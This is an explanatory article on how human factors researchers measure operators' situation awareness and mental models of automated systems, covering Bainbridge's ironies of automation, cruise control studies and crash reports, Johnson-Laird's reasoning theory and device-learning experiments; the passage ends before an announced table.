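# Situation awareness and mental models as measures of how operators understand automated systems

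## What it means to understand an automated system

Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, have long asked whether operators understand automated systems well enough to be in charge of them. For example, they might ask whether a pilot knows what the autopilot will do next, or whether a software developer can tell when a coding agent has gone wrong. In this field, an operator is anyone who uses, supervises or can take over from an automated system. Two concepts cover most of what an operator might understand. Situation awareness (SA) is knowledge of the present situation, which the engineer Mica Endsley divides into perceiving what is there, comprehending what it means and projecting what will happen next. A mental model of a system is a person's lasting knowledge of how the system works and behaves. The psychologist Philip Johnson-Laird uses "mental model"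 more narrowly, for a temporary representation of one way things could be, which people build in order to reason. AI researchers also use "situational awareness" for a different subject, a model's knowledge of its own circumstances, such as whether it is in a test or in real use. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) and *The Reasoning Trap* (2026) use the term in this sense.

### What automation leaves to people

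The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that designers who see human operators as unreliable try to replace them with automation. But the operators are left with the tasks that can't be automated, whether or not those tasks make a sensible job together. These usually include watching the automatic controller and stepping in when it fails. Her examples come mostly from process plants, with some from flight decks.

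Operators need manual skill to take over from an automated system, and that skill fades without practice. An experienced operator can move a process to a new level with a few adjustments, and the output settles smoothly. A beginner overshoots, and the output swings around the target. Someone who has spent a long time watching a controller do this work may have become a beginner again, and will have to take over when something is already wrong with the process.

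Bainbridge distinguished two kinds of knowledge that operators need to understand an automated system. Long-term knowledge is what the operator knows about how the process can behave. People recall it easily only if they use it often, and they acquire it by acting on the process and seeing what happens, so classroom teaching without practice does little. "Working storage" is the operator's running grasp of the current state. It consists less of raw readings than of conclusions about what the process is about to do and how the operator will have to respond. It takes time to build up, so manual operators would come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before taking over to get a feel for the plant. An operator who has to take over in an emergency does not have that time.

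Bainbridge thought it close to impossible for a person to monitor an automated system effectively. She concluded from laboratory studies of vigilance that even a highly motivated person cannot keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens. Making operators keep a log does not solve this, because people will copy down a reading without taking it in. A deeper difficulty is that companies install the computer because it decides faster than a person and weighs more factors, so the operator cannot check its decisions as it makes them and can only judge whether the results look acceptable.

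The last irony Bainbridge describes is that the most successful automation may need the most operator training, because its operators rarely get to practise. She drew on other people's control-room and cockpit studies rather than an experiment of her own, and reported a concern that automated plants were relying on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations would not have. To find out whether that concern is justified, researchers have to measure what operators know.

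### One driver, three questions

Adaptive cruise control is a good test case because it is easy to picture. Ordinary cruise control holds a speed that the driver sets. Adaptive cruise control also uses radar, a camera or both to detect slower vehicles ahead. When it detects one, it eases off or brakes to keep a set distance, then speeds up again once the lane is clear. The driver still has to steer and watch the road.

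Suppose a car with this device is doing 70 mph when the vehicle in front changes lanes, revealing a stationary car. A researcher interested in what the driver understands could ask about the system's present state, such as whether it is tracking a vehicle. The answer changes from second to second, and the driver has to get it from the dashboard and the view ahead. The researcher could instead ask how the system works, such as whether it brakes for stationary cars, which the driver could answer without being in the car.

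Working out why the car has not slowed takes both kinds of knowledge and some reasoning. The sensors may not have detected the stationary car, or they may have detected it and the software may be designed to filter it out. The system may have locked on to a vehicle in the next lane. Or the gap may still be long enough that braking will start in a moment, which is the only case in which the driver can safely wait. Johnson-Laird's theory is about how people think through sets of possibilities like this one, and why they miss some of them.

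There is no general answer to whether an automated system will brake for a stationary car. According to *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode and Stationary Vehicles* (2026), by the US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates transport accidents, the adaptive cruise control in the 2022 Ford Mustang Mach-E does not slow down above 65 mph for a vehicle that its sensors have never registered as moving. *Collisions Involving Ford BlueCruise* (2025), by the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, puts the threshold at 62 mph. Ford designed the system this way because, at long range, the sensors can mistake a sign or an overpass for a stopped car, and braking suddenly for nothing endangers the traffic behind. The owner's manual warns about the system's limits in general but does not mention this one. NHTSA found a pattern of reports from owners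 who had expected the car to brake and had to brake hard themselves.

Adaptive cruise control systems from other makers respond differently to stationary vehicles. According to Volvo's *Switching target vehicles with Adaptive Cruise Control*, a car following another at more than about 30 km/h (20 mph) will ignore a stationary vehicle that comes into view when the car ahead moves away, and will accelerate to its stored speed. In the manual for a newer model, Volvo's *Adaptive cruise control conditions and limitations*, the system tries to stop behind a stopped vehicle but may fail to react at high speed. Mopar's *Cruise Control Systems* states that the 2022 Wagoneer's system does not react to stationary objects, including a stopped vehicle in a traffic jam. Honda's *About Adaptive Cruise Control (ACC) with Low Speed Follow* describes a system that can follow a detected car to a halt. A driver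 who learned on the Honda and then rents the Wagoneer has a mental model that no longer fits the car.

A driver can lack knowledge of the state without lacking knowledge of the system, and vice versa. In a February 2024 crash in San Antonio that the NTSB investigated, a Ford Mach-E in hands-free mode hit a stationary Honda at about 75 mph, killing the Honda's driver. The NTSB concluded that the Ford's driver was distracted, probably by the navigation screen. Knowing about the 65 mph rule would not help a driver who is not looking. An attentive driver who believes that the car brakes for everything may see the stopped vehicle in good time but wait for the car to brake. The two failures can be hard to tell apart in real cases. The NTSB also blamed overreliance on the automation, which can come from a wrong belief about the system or just from habit.

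### Turning understanding into a score

Researchers cannot observe this knowledge directly, so they operationalise it by choosing a procedure that yields an observation, usually a number, and using that to represent the concept. Moens, Lydon and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Situation Awareness*, found 38 tools for SA alone in 14 earlier reviews, and some of the popular ones produce results that barely agree.

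The easiest way to measure understanding is self-report, which means asking people how much they understand. Carney, Gaspar and colleagues (2022), in *An Examination of How Longer-Term Exposure and User Experiences Affect Drivers' Mental Models*, show how it can mislead. They recruited 39 people who had just bought their first car with adaptive cruise control and gave them the same 20-item true/false test six times over six months. Drivers rated their confidence in each answer from 1 to 4. Among the 37 who finished, average confidence rose clearly, from about 2.8 to 3.4, while average scores rose from 69% to 75%, which could be due to chance. One group of 12 drivers ended with an average score of 67% and a confidence of about 3.6. Guessing would average 50%, so these drivers were nearly certain of their answers despite knowing rather little.

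The true/false statements are objective questions, meaning the researcher can mark each answer right or wrong. One read "May not correctly detect stopped vehicles in your lane", and the correct answer was "true". The word "may" matters because Carney and colleagues accepted owners of any make, and a more definite statement would have been true of some owners' cars and false of others. The researchers also showed the drivers three traffic scenes and asked how the system might behave and why, which comes closer to testing inference.

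Objective questions about the present state are harder to arrange, because the state keeps changing. In *Predicting Situation Awareness from Physiological Signals*, Smith, Endsley (Tristan, not Mica) and Clark (2025) had 31 people run a simplified aircraft simulator for 24 minutes. Twelve times, the experimenters paused the simulation, blanked the displays and asked 18 yes-or-no questions from a bank of 91. A participant might be asked whether a certain fuel pump was on, whether the level in a tank was rising or falling, or whether the tank would drop below its limit within 30 seconds. Answering the pump question takes only an up-to-date look at the panel, but predicting the tank's level also requires knowing how the pumps feed it, so a test of situation awareness is partly a test of the mental model.

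Behaviour is another source of evidence. Carney and colleagues put 27 of their drivers in a simulator where the cruise control failed to respond to a slow motorcycle, a work zone and a car at the edge of its lane. They timed how long each driver took to brake or steer. Response time is the outcome that matters on the road, but it is a poor measure of knowledge, because a driver who distrusts all gadgets can brake early without understanding the system. Moens and colleagues similarly object to using performance as a measure of SA, because other factors also affect performance.

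Finally, Smith and colleagues tried to predict the question scores from bodily signals recorded during the flights (brain activity, eye movements, heartbeat, breathing and skin conductance). They measured accuracy with Q², where 1 means perfect prediction on new data and 0 means no better than always guessing the average. Q² was 0.36 for the total score and 0.00 for the comprehension questions alone. Sensors have the advantage of not interrupting anyone. But the signals also vary with workload and stress, as Moens and colleagues note, and in this study they could be interpreted only by comparing them with the question scores.

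### How to tell whether a measure is any good

In this literature, a measure's sensitivity is how often it detects a difference that theory predicts. If ten experiments each compare a clear display with a confusing one, and the measure separates the two in eight of them, its sensitivity is 80%. The figure depends on the theory being right, because if two displays are equally good, a measure that correctly finds no difference is still counted as having missed one.

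A test is reliable if it gives consistent results. If a driver scores 15 out of 20 on Monday and 9 on Thursday without having learned or forgotten anything in between, the test is unreliable. Researchers also use a statistic called Cronbach's alpha to check whether a test's items are consistent with one another, and they commonly require a value of at least 0.70. Even a perfectly reliable test can measure the wrong thing, as when a rating of understanding consistently reflects self-confidence instead.

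Predictive validity is how strongly scores go with performance on the task. Researchers usually express it as a correlation, r, which runs from −1 through 0 (no straight-line relationship) to +1. Suppose five drivers score 10, 12, 14, 16 and 18 on a test of cruise control, and take 6, 4, 5, 3 and 2 seconds to react when the system fails. To get r:

1. Subtract the average from each value. The scores become −4, −2, 0, 2 and 4, and the times become 2, 0, 1, −1 and −2.
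2. Multiply each driver's pair and add up the products, which gives −18.
3. Square the differences and add them up separately, which gives 40 for the scores and 10 for the times.
4. Divide −18 by the square root of 40 × 10, which is 20.

The result is r = −0.9, which is negative because higher scores go with shorter times. Squaring r gives the share of the variation in one quantity that goes along with the other, here 81%. An r of 0.3 corresponds to only 9%.

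Among the 27 drivers in the simulator, Carney and colleagues found no significant correlation between test score and reaction time in any of the three events. They attributed this to the small sample, which is plausible because with 27 people, a correlation has to reach about 0.38 in either direction to be statistically significant by the usual test. When they added the drivers from an earlier experiment, the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *The Impact of Driver's Mental Models of Advanced Vehicle Technologies on Safety and Performance* (2020), higher scores went with faster reactions in all three events in the combined data.

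In the earlier experiment, however, researchers sorted 78 drivers into two groups of 39 by their answers to a screening questionnaire, which covered previous experience with the device, and then taught only the stronger group about the device's limits. That group scored 93% on the test and the other 66%, so the combined correlation partly reflects the gap between experienced, trained drivers and the rest. The correlation is decent evidence that drivers who know the device well react sooner when it fails, but much weaker evidence that the questionnaire can identify which ordinary owners will brake too late.

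## Johnson-Laird's theory of reasoning with models, 1943 to the present

The Scottish psychologist Kenneth Craik proposed in 1943 that people carry "small-scale models" of reality in their heads. They run a model faster than events unfold to predict what is coming and decide what to do, as Johnson-Laird and Ragni recount in *Reasoning about possibilities* (2024). Craik thought a model only had to produce the same outputs as the real thing when given the same inputs. His example was Lord Kelvin's tide predictor, a machine of shafts and gears that calculated the tides although nothing in it resembled the earth, the moon or the sea. However, Craik thought that people reason with verbal rules rather than with models.

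Johnson-Laird started about 25 years later with a different problem, how people understand what they hear and read. He proposed that they build a model of the situation the words describe. He then argued, against Craik, that people also reason with these models. He set out the theory in *Mental Models* (1983) and, with the psychologist Ruth Byrne, in *Deduction* (1991). People build these temporary models by drawing on their lasting knowledge, including their knowledge of how a device works.

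### From premises to a conclusion

Goldvarg and Johnson-Laird (2000), in *Illusions in modal reasoning*, use the example of a computer with a flaw in its memory or in its software, or both. Suppose an engineer knows this, tests the memory and finds nothing wrong with it. According to the theory, the engineer reasons roughly as follows:

1. Build a model of each possibility. There are three: a flaw in memory, a flaw in the software, and a flaw in both.
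2. Add the new fact and drop every model that conflicts with it. Only the model with a flaw in the software is left.
3. Look in the remaining model for something that nobody has stated yet. Here, it is that the software is flawed.
4. Search for a counterexample, which is a possibility that fits everything the engineer knows but not the conclusion. There isn't one, so the conclusion is valid.

A conclusion is necessary if it holds in every model, probable if it holds in most, and possible if it holds in at least one.

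People often don't look for counterexamples to their conclusions. Johnson-Laird (2010), in *Mental models and human reasoning*, describes an experiment in which participants read that all the Frenchmen in a restaurant were gourmets and that some of the gourmets were wine-drinkers. Most concluded that some of the Frenchmen drank wine. This doesn't follow, because the gourmets who drank wine might not be French. Other participants read instead that some of the gourmets were Italians, and hardly any of them concluded that some of the Frenchmen were Italians. The two problems have the same logical form, but people look for another model when the first one leads to an absurd conclusion. People can find counterexamples when they look. In another study, participants who had to justify their answers used counterexamples for about half of the conclusions that were compatible with the premises but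 did not follow from them.

Johnson-Laird illustrates the danger of relying on a single model with the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a car ferry that capsized off Zeebrugge in March 1987 after leaving harbour with its bow doors open. The captain had assumed that the crew had shut them.

Unlike Craik's tide predictor, Johnson-Laird's models are meant to be iconic, which means that the parts of the model stand in the same relations as the parts of what it represents. An iconic model doesn't have to be a picture, because people can have one of something they can't visualise. People reason more slowly about relations that call up vivid images, such as "dirtier than", probably because the images contain irrelevant detail.

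Iconic models explain how people can notice relations they haven't been told about. Johnson-Laird's *Models and Rational Deductions* compares two descriptions of a table. In the first, the plate has a cup to its right and a spoon to its left, with a knife in front of the spoon and a saucer in front of the cup. Only one layout fits, and it shows at once that the knife is to the left of the saucer. In the second, the cup and the spoon are both to the left of the plate, the knife is in front of the spoon, and the saucer is in front of the plate. The knife is still to the left of the saucer, but two layouts fit because the cup and the spoon could be in either order.

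Someone reasoning by logical rules should find the two-layout problem easier, since the description states directly that the spoon is to the left of the plate. In the one-layout problem, they first have to work out that the spoon is to the left of the cup. But people find the two-layout problem harder, as expected if they reason by building models.

The more models a problem needs, the longer people take and the more mistakes they make. They have to hold the models in working memory, the limited store for what a person is currently thinking about, and Johnson-Laird estimates that more than three cause trouble. In one study, participants were told that Raphael was in Tacoma or Julia was in Atlanta, but not both, and that Julia was in Atlanta or Paul was in Philadelphia, but not both. This leaves two possibilities. Either Julia is in Atlanta and neither man is in his city, or both men are in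 their cities and Julia is not in Atlanta. About 75% of Princeton students drew a correct conclusion. When the researchers allowed both halves of each statement to be true, there were five possibilities, and fewer than 30% of the students were correct. Among the general public, the figure fell from just over 20% to less than 5%. The most common conclusions fitted only one of the possibilities.

### The principle of truth

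To save working memory, people leave things out of their models. Johnson-Laird and Savary (1999), in *Illusory inferences*, call this the principle of truth: people represent explicitly what is true and not what is false. It applies twice over. People leave out the cases that a statement rules out, such as a computer with no flaw at all. And within each remaining possibility, they leave out the parts of the statement that are false there. Johnson-Laird calls what is left a mental model, and calls a version with the false parts filled in a fully explicit model. For the statement about the computer, they are:

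| Possibility | Mental model | Fully explicit model |
|---|---|---|
| Flaw in memory only | memory | memory, no flaw in software |
| Flaw in software only | software | no flaw in memory, software |
| Flaw in both | memory, software | memory, software |

The principle concerns falsity, not negative words. If someone says that a hand of cards has no ace, people do represent the ace's absence in the possibilities where the statement is true.

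In the theory, intuition uses mental models and is fast. Deliberation can fill them in, but it is slow and fails when working memory runs out. Johnson-Laird illustrates the difference with an electrical circuit in which a short always blows the fuse. People told that there was a short see immediately that the fuse blew, but many people told that the fuse did not blow say that nothing follows. Their mental model contains a short and a blown fuse, along with a vague note that there are other cases. Learning that the fuse did not blow rules out the case they had modeled and leaves only the note. To answer correctly, they must spell out the other cases: an overload may blow the fuse without a short, or there may be neither a short nor a blown fuse. Only the last case fits, so there was no short.

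### Illusory inferences

Leaving what is false out of a mental model is usually harmless, but for some problems it leads almost everyone to the same wrong answer. Johnson-Laird discovered this by accident while debugging a computer program that implemented his theory. The program derived a conclusion from its mental models but classified the same conclusion as invalid when it used fully explicit models. He couldn't find a bug, and when he checked the problem by hand, the program's output was correct. He then had to correct the theory, because he and Byrne had assumed that people go wrong by overlooking some of the correct possibilities, but in these problems people's models may include none of them.

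Johnson-Laird and Savary gave two such problems to 16 Princeton students, and all 16 drew the predicted wrong conclusion both times. The problems used the word "if", however, and researchers disagree about what "if" means, so the students could have been reasoning correctly from a different reading. The following problem, which Johnson-Laird discusses in his 2010 article, avoids "if". Only one of these statements about a hand of cards is true:

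- The hand has a king or an ace, or both.
- The hand has a queen or an ace, or both.
- The hand has a jack or a ten, or both.

Could there be an ace in the hand? In one experiment, 95% of participants said yes. The mental models support this answer, because an ace appears among the possibilities for the king statement and again among those for the queen statement. But an ace would make both of those statements true, and only one statement is true. Fully explicit models give the possible hands:

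- If the king statement is the true one, the other two are false, so the hand has no queen, ace, jack or ten. It has a king.
- If the queen statement is the true one, the hand has no king, ace, jack or ten. It has a queen.
- If the jack statement is the true one, the hand has no king, queen or ace. It has a jack, a ten or both.

None of these five hands contains an ace.

Johnson-Laird and Goldvarg (1997), in *How to Make the Impossible Seem Possible*, gave 20 Princeton students reasoning problems. The students were right 1% of the time on illusions, in which something impossible seemed possible, and 90% of the time on comparable problems where mental models give the correct answer. Their average confidence on a five-point scale was 4.17 for the illusions and 4.13 for the comparison problems. Their confidence was as poor a guide to their accuracy as that of the new cruise control owners in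 the study by Carney and colleagues.

In a second experiment, Johnson-Laird and Goldvarg tested whether the illusory problems were hard because of their wording. They used the same statements for both kinds of problem and changed only the question. Students were right on 22% of the illusory questions and 79% of the others, which is good evidence that the wording did not cause the errors.

If the mistake comes from ignoring what is false, reminding people to consider it should help. Yingrui Yang and Johnson-Laird reported the first effective remedy, for problems with words such as "all" and "none", in *How to eliminate illusions in quantified reasoning* (2000). Goldvarg and Johnson-Laird also reduced the illusions by telling people to check their conclusions against the rule that only one statement was true.

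Sangeet Khemlani and Johnson-Laird tested two remedies in 2009. They gave 17 Princeton students two sets of problems about sweets. Between the sets, they told one group to choose an answer and then check that it respected the stated relation between the premises, for instance that one was true and one false. This group also saw a worked example. Its share of correct answers on the illusory problems rose from 13% to 38%, while the other group's fell from 16% to 8%. The same instructions had failed in an online version, and the researchers thought this was because people had not followed them properly.

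The other remedy was a question that made people combine the statements. Participants learned that an entrée consists of a meat course and a vegetable course, read one statement about meat and salad and another about salad and vegetables, and had to say whether an entrée was possible. Across problems of this kind, 78% of answers were correct, compared with 61% when the question just listed the courses. The extra step did not help with problems about who was standing in front of whom, where accuracy was 52% with it and 61% without it, a difference that could be due to chance. Guessing would give 50%. The remedies work to some extent, but even the students who had just learned exactly what to check got most of the illusory problems wrong.

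### Finding faults

The theory predicts how people look for faults. When people list the possibilities for a flaw in memory or software, they tend to list the three mental models in the table, so they should cope with a simple diagnosis. They should do worse when the diagnosis depends on something being false. Suppose two technicians examine a machine and only one of them is right. One thinks the fault is in the memory or the software, or both, and the other thinks it is in the cable or the software, or both. Most people would presumably suspect the software first because it appears in both reports. But a software fault would make both technicians right, so the software must be fine. This problem has the same structure as the card problem, and it would take an experiment to find out whether trained engineers make the same mistake.

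Diagnosis usually begins when a machine does something unexpected. Johnson-Laird found that people faced with a surprising fact tend to invent a cause for it, rather than change their beliefs as little as possible, as philosophers and psychologists have often argued they do. Participants read that if someone pulled the trigger then the gun fired, and that someone pulled the trigger but the gun did not fire. They typically said something like "someone emptied the gun and there were no bullets in its chamber", rather than concluding that the rule has exceptions. More than 500 of Italy's best school-leavers rated explanations of this sort as more probable than either half alone, but two things can't be more likely to be true together than one of them is by itself.

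Inventing causes helps an operator work out why a car has not braked. But these results suggest that operators will overestimate how likely a good causal story is to be true. Khemlani and Johnson-Laird also found that people have more trouble detecting an inconsistency once they have explained it, so an operator who already has an explanation may stop noticing that something is wrong.

### Models that unfold in time

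A kinematic model represents a sequence of events by going through them in order. Johnson-Laird studies these models with a toy railway, a straight track with a siding that cars enter and leave from the left. Five cars, A B C D E, stand at the left end of the track. All but one of them go into the siding, and the one left behind moves to the right end. Then each car in the siding comes out in turn and follows it. To work out the final order, a person can imagine the moves:

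1. E is nearest the siding and goes in first, followed by D, C and B. A stays behind.
2. A moves to the right end.
3. B went in last, so it comes out first and stops behind A. C, D and E follow.
4. From left to right, the cars now read E D C B A.

Adults and even 10-year-olds can solve this problem. The children gesture as if they were moving the cars, and they do worse if the experimenter stops them from gesturing.

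Johnson-Laird, Khemlani and Goodwin (2015), in *Logic, probability, and human reasoning*, report that the difficulty of working out the result of a procedure depends on the procedure's complexity, measured by the length of its shortest description, and not on the number of moves. Reversing a train of six cars takes more moves than interleaving its two halves to get A D B E C F. But the instructions for interleaving are more complex, because one car has to go into the siding and come out again twice, and fewer people predict the result correctly. Predicting what an automated system will do next is a similar task. If the finding carries over, operators should find a long but repetitive sequence easier to follow than a short irregular one.

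### What researchers measure

Most of the evidence comes from measures of response time and accuracy, the share of people who draw or accept the correct conclusion. Researchers compare problems that need one model with problems that need several. One experiment described games of one-on-one basketball drawn from four people, with two rules: if Alan is playing then Betty is playing, and if Cheryl is playing then David is not. Answering "Can Betty be playing?" needs only one model, such as a game between Alan and Betty. Answering "Must Betty be playing?" requires all three possible games: Betty against Alan, Cheryl or David. The answer to both questions is yes, but people answer the "can" question faster and more accurately. When the correct answer is no, people do better on the "must" question, since a single counterexample shows that someone need not be playing.

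Researchers also use a more direct method, asking people to list the possibilities that a statement allows. Given the rule "If you wear a white shirt then you wear green trousers", children of 8 or 9 tend to list only the white shirt with the green trousers. At 11 or 12 they add the case with neither, and at 14 or 15 they add the green trousers without the white shirt. According to Johnson-Laird and Ragni, working memory capacity predicts how many possibilities they list better than age does.

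These measures are easy to interpret because the researcher supplies the premises and knows the right answer. Operators usually aren't given the premises. The driver approaching a stationary car has to know that the software may filter out stationary objects before including that possibility in a mental model. A reasoning test does not show whether the driver knows this.

### Rival accounts

When Johnson-Laird developed the theory, most psychologists who studied reasoning believed in a mental logic. On this view, people extract the logical form of a sentence, such as "A or B", and apply unconscious rules to it. Inferences that need longer proofs should be harder, and some experiments support this. Johnson-Laird objects that nobody has a procedure for extracting the logical form of everyday sentences, which often depends on knowledge and context. Logic also allows infinitely many pointless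 conclusions, such as one that repeats a premise, and never requires anyone to withdraw a valid conclusion that the facts contradict.

The illusory inferences are Johnson-Laird's strongest evidence against mental logic. Valid rules cannot produce them, and adding invalid rules to explain them risks making the whole system inconsistent. They are weaker evidence for his own theory, since Philipp Koralus and Salvador Mascarenhas explain some of them differently. On their account, people treat an "or" statement as a question and the next premise as an answer to it.

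Other psychologists have replaced logic with probability. In their theories, people believe "if A then C" to the extent that C is probable given A, and in the simplest case they accept a conclusion when it is at least as probable as the premise. These theories allow people to change their minds when new evidence arrives, which Johnson-Laird and colleagues acknowledge as an advantage.

Khemlani, Byrne and Johnson-Laird (2018), in *Facts and Possibilities*, tested the probabilistic approach with inferences from "A or B but not both" to "A or B or both". The conclusion can't be less probable than the premise, so people should accept the inference, but only 3% did in the experiment the paper cites. Khemlani and colleagues explain that the premise rules out A and B together, while the conclusion allows it. They argue that people weren't simply reacting to the clash between "not both" and "or both",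 because 24% accepted the reverse inference, which contains the same clash. This argument is only partly convincing, because 24% is also low, and they have to introduce a weaker sense of "follows" to explain why anyone accepts the reverse inference.

*Facts and Possibilities* also changed what the theory takes "A or B or both" to mean. Earlier versions treated the statement's models as alternatives, at least one of which was true. In the new version, the statement means that A alone, B alone, and both together are each possible, unless the person learns otherwise. This explains why about nine in ten people infer "possibly A" from "A or B or both", although the inference is invalid in standard modal logic, the logic of possibility and necessity. (If B is true and A is impossible, the premise is true and the conclusion is false.) Critics objected that the three cases are possible for almost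 any two statements, so nearly every "or" statement would be true. Khemlani and colleagues answer that an "or" statement also rules out the case where both parts are false.

Johnson-Laird and Ragni extend this account to statements that use the word "possible". They argue that "possibly A" presupposes "possibly not A", but that people include the second possibility only if they deliberate. In one of their experiments, participants read that it was possible that Alex was in Erie, and that if Alex was in Erie then Eddy was in Fremont. The correct conclusion is that Eddy is possibly in Fremont, but slightly more than half of the participants concluded that he was there. An operator who makes the same mistake would read that a sensor may have failed and conclude that it has failed.

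The dispute between this theory and its rivals is not settled, and most of the experiments cited here come from Johnson-Laird and his collaborators. They also compared seven theories on six experiments about "all", "some" and "none", and their own program predicted people's conclusions better than the main probabilistic theory did. Johnson-Laird and Ragni leave open whether someone could modify a modal logic to fit how people reason about possibilities.

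## Mental models as knowledge of a device, 1983 to 2010

In 1983, the year of Johnson-Laird's *Mental Models*, the psychologists Dedre Gentner and Albert Stevens published a collection of research under the same title. Most of its contributors studied what people believe about particular things, such as electricity, heat, moving objects and machines. Human factors researchers who test an operator's "mental model" of a system are usually testing this kind of lasting knowledge.

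The collection opens with *Some Observations on Mental Models* by the cognitive scientist Donald Norman. Norman calls the device a person uses the "target system". A designer, teacher or scientist invents the "conceptual model", an accurate, consistent and complete account of the device. The user's "mental model" is what the user believes about the device. It develops through use and only has to be good enough to get results. Norman also distinguishes the mental model from the researcher's model of it. An operator's score on a questionnaire is part of the researcher's model.

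Norman watched people think aloud as they did arithmetic on three kinds of hand-held calculator. They had reasonable experience with the machines, but they pressed the clear key far more than necessary, even on calculators that didn't need clearing. Most had used several calculators and mixed up their features. Extra clearing gave them one rule that worked on every machine, so they didn't have to remember which ones needed it. Norman concluded that mental models are incomplete and unstable, that people confuse similar devices, and that they will do extra physical work to save mental effort. He also thought people were poor at "running" their models in their heads to predict what a device will do.

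In *On Looking into the Black Box* (1985, published as an article in 1986), the engineers William Rouse and Nancy Morris complained that many researchers used "mental model" to mean knowledge in general, in which case research on mental models would show only that people have to know something to do their jobs. They proposed defining a mental model as what lets a person describe what a system is for and what it looks like, explain how it works and what it is doing, and predict what it will do next. They admitted that this definition did not fully separate mental models from other knowledge, but a researcher who uses it knows to ask people for a description, an explanation or a prediction.

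A person can often predict what a system will do without being able to explain why. *Mental models*, a set of UC Irvine course notes, distinguishes functional models of how a system behaves from structural models of how it works inside. A functional model is enough for everyday use. A structural model helps when something breaks down, but it is hard to acquire just by using the system. A Ford driver with a functional model might know that above 65 mph the car won't slow down for a stopped vehicle. A driver with a structural model would know that the software ignores objects the sensors have never registered as moving, and could work out that the car may respond to a vehicle that brakes to a halt ahead but not to one that was already stopped.

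### The phaser bank

Most people use a telephone well without understanding the network. In *The Role of a Mental Model in Learning to Operate a Device*, the psychologists David Kieras and Susan Bovair (1983) tested whether knowing how a device works inside helps people operate it. They used an invented control panel with a power switch, a selector, two buttons and four lights, and the aim was to make one of the lights flash.

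They told 20 people that the panel fired the phasers, a kind of ray gun, on the starship Enterprise from *Star Trek*. These people studied a diagram of the power supply. Power flows from the ship to an energy booster, which feeds a main and a secondary accumulator. The selector connects one accumulator to the phaser bank, and that accumulator's button fires the phasers. Each person had to pass a quiz on this before going on. Another 20 people got no explanation. Both groups then memorized the same ten procedures, two for normal operation and eight for malfunctions. They took two tests immediately afterwards and another a week later.

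| | Explanation | No explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Average time to learn a procedure | 194 s | 270 s |
| Correct on all three tests combined | 80% | 67% |
| Correct after a week | 78% | 71% |
| Used a shortcut when there was one, after a week | 48% | 16% |
| Average time to carry out a procedure as taught | 16.8 s | 20.1 s |

Kieras and Bovair deliberately put unnecessary steps into some of the procedures, such as trying to fire when the power is on but the booster's light stays off. People who knew what the booster did were much more likely to take the shortcut of skipping this step.

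The explanation didn't save time overall. People took 1,141 seconds on average to learn it, and it saved them about 760 seconds over the ten procedures. It also caused some mistakes. In 28% of the explanation group's errors, people failed to press the firing button when they should have, compared with 5% of the other group's. They had wrongly concluded that the phasers could not fire.

Kieras and Bovair thought the explanation helped because people could use it to work out the procedures and reconstruct steps they had forgotten. In a second experiment, they gave ten students the panel without teaching them any procedures. The five who had studied the explanation needed 7.4 actions on average to make the light flash for the first time, using a method that takes at least 7. Four of the other five began with a method that takes 5 actions, but needed 26 on average. All five in this group said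 at some point that the device was unreliable or random, and three suspected the experimenters of tricking them. But they caught up with practice, and by their third round of malfunctions they needed about as many actions as the explanation group had needed in its second.

The explanation contained several kinds of information, any of which might have made the difference. Kieras (1984), in *A Simulation Model for Procedure Inference From a Mental Model*, separated the effect of the story from that of knowing how the device was connected. He analysed the results of 30 students, who had one try at each of ten situations. Some learned how the controls and components were connected, either with the *Star Trek* story or with neutral names such as "pulser". Others learned the fictional physics of phasers, including antimatter and dilithium crystals, but nothing about the controls. The rest learned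 nothing about the device.

Students who knew the connections needed an average of 6.3 actions, with or without the story. Those who had studied only the physics needed 17.7, and those who knew nothing needed 24.3. The difference between 17.7 and 24.3 was not statistically significant, but each of these groups had only five students, so the story may have helped a little. Knowing the connections clearly helped much more. Kieras also wrote a computer program that worked out the procedures from the connections and the rule that power flows along them. The program predicted where students would pause to think, and their response times supported its predictions.

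Research on real jobs also suggests that general principles are of little use to operators by themselves. Rouse and Morris cite several independent studies of process control in which teaching people the underlying theory did not improve their performance, and sometimes made it worse. In two studies, scores on tests of theory did not correlate significantly with performance. A 1959 study of electronics technicians found that they knew the most theory and were worst at troubleshooting just after their training. Three years later, the reverse was true. A test can therefore measure real knowledge of a system and still not predict who will cope when the system fails. To predict that, its questions should cover facts that an operator could use to decide what to do.

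### Ways of eliciting a mental model

Elicitation means getting a person's mental model into a form that other people can examine. One way is to have people think aloud while they use the system, as Norman did with the calculators. Rouse and Morris thought this was good for finding out what people think about, but not how they think. It also works badly for knowledge that isn't verbal. Air traffic controllers, for example, had difficulty putting their "picture" of the traffic into words. In interviews, people may also give the answer they think the interviewer wants. Process control operators acted differently from how they had said they would in various situations.

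In teach-back, people explain the system as if they were teaching it to someone else, and the researcher analyses the explanation for gaps and mistakes. Kieras and Bovair similarly asked people to describe the panel and how they thought it worked. Many people in the group given no explanation of the device had worked out that one switch controlled the power and that the selector chose between paths. But they had little idea what the device was for, and one suggested "a security board".

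In a prediction question, the researcher describes a situation and asks what the system will do. The answers can reveal knowledge that people cannot put into words. In one study that Rouse and Morris cite, people predicted the next values in a series but had trouble saying how they did it. A wrong prediction is harder to interpret, because the person may understand the system but have misread its current state. Interviewing the person afterwards can help establish whether this happened. *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (Mueller, Hoffman and colleagues, 2019) recommends combining prediction questions with interviews to study people's mental models of AI.

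Other methods show how people organise what they know. In card sorting, people group or order cards that each have a concept or an action written on them. People can also rate how closely related each pair of concepts is, and a computer program turns the ratings into a network. Rating every pair becomes laborious as the number of concepts grows, because 6 concepts make 15 pairs but 20 make 190.

All of these methods may change what they are meant to measure, because having to explain a device may make people think about it properly for the first time. Rouse and Morris compared this to Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, though they called the comparison a conjecture.

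### Scoring a network

Pathfinder is a widely used program for turning ratings into networks. It removes the direct link between two concepts if there is an indirect route of stronger links. Suppose someone rates the relatedness of the power switch and the booster as 7 out of 7, the booster and the main accumulator also as 7, and the power switch and the main accumulator as 4. Pathfinder removes the link between the switch and the accumulator because both links through the booster are stronger.

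The researcher can then compare a novice's network with an expert's. In Kieras and Bovair's second experiment, a couple of the students who had studied the explanation seemed to think that the selector came before the accumulators, when it comes after them. The table shows what such a student's network might look like, next to an expert's. For each component, Pathfinder's similarity score, C, divides the number of neighbours that appear in both networks by the number that appear in either.

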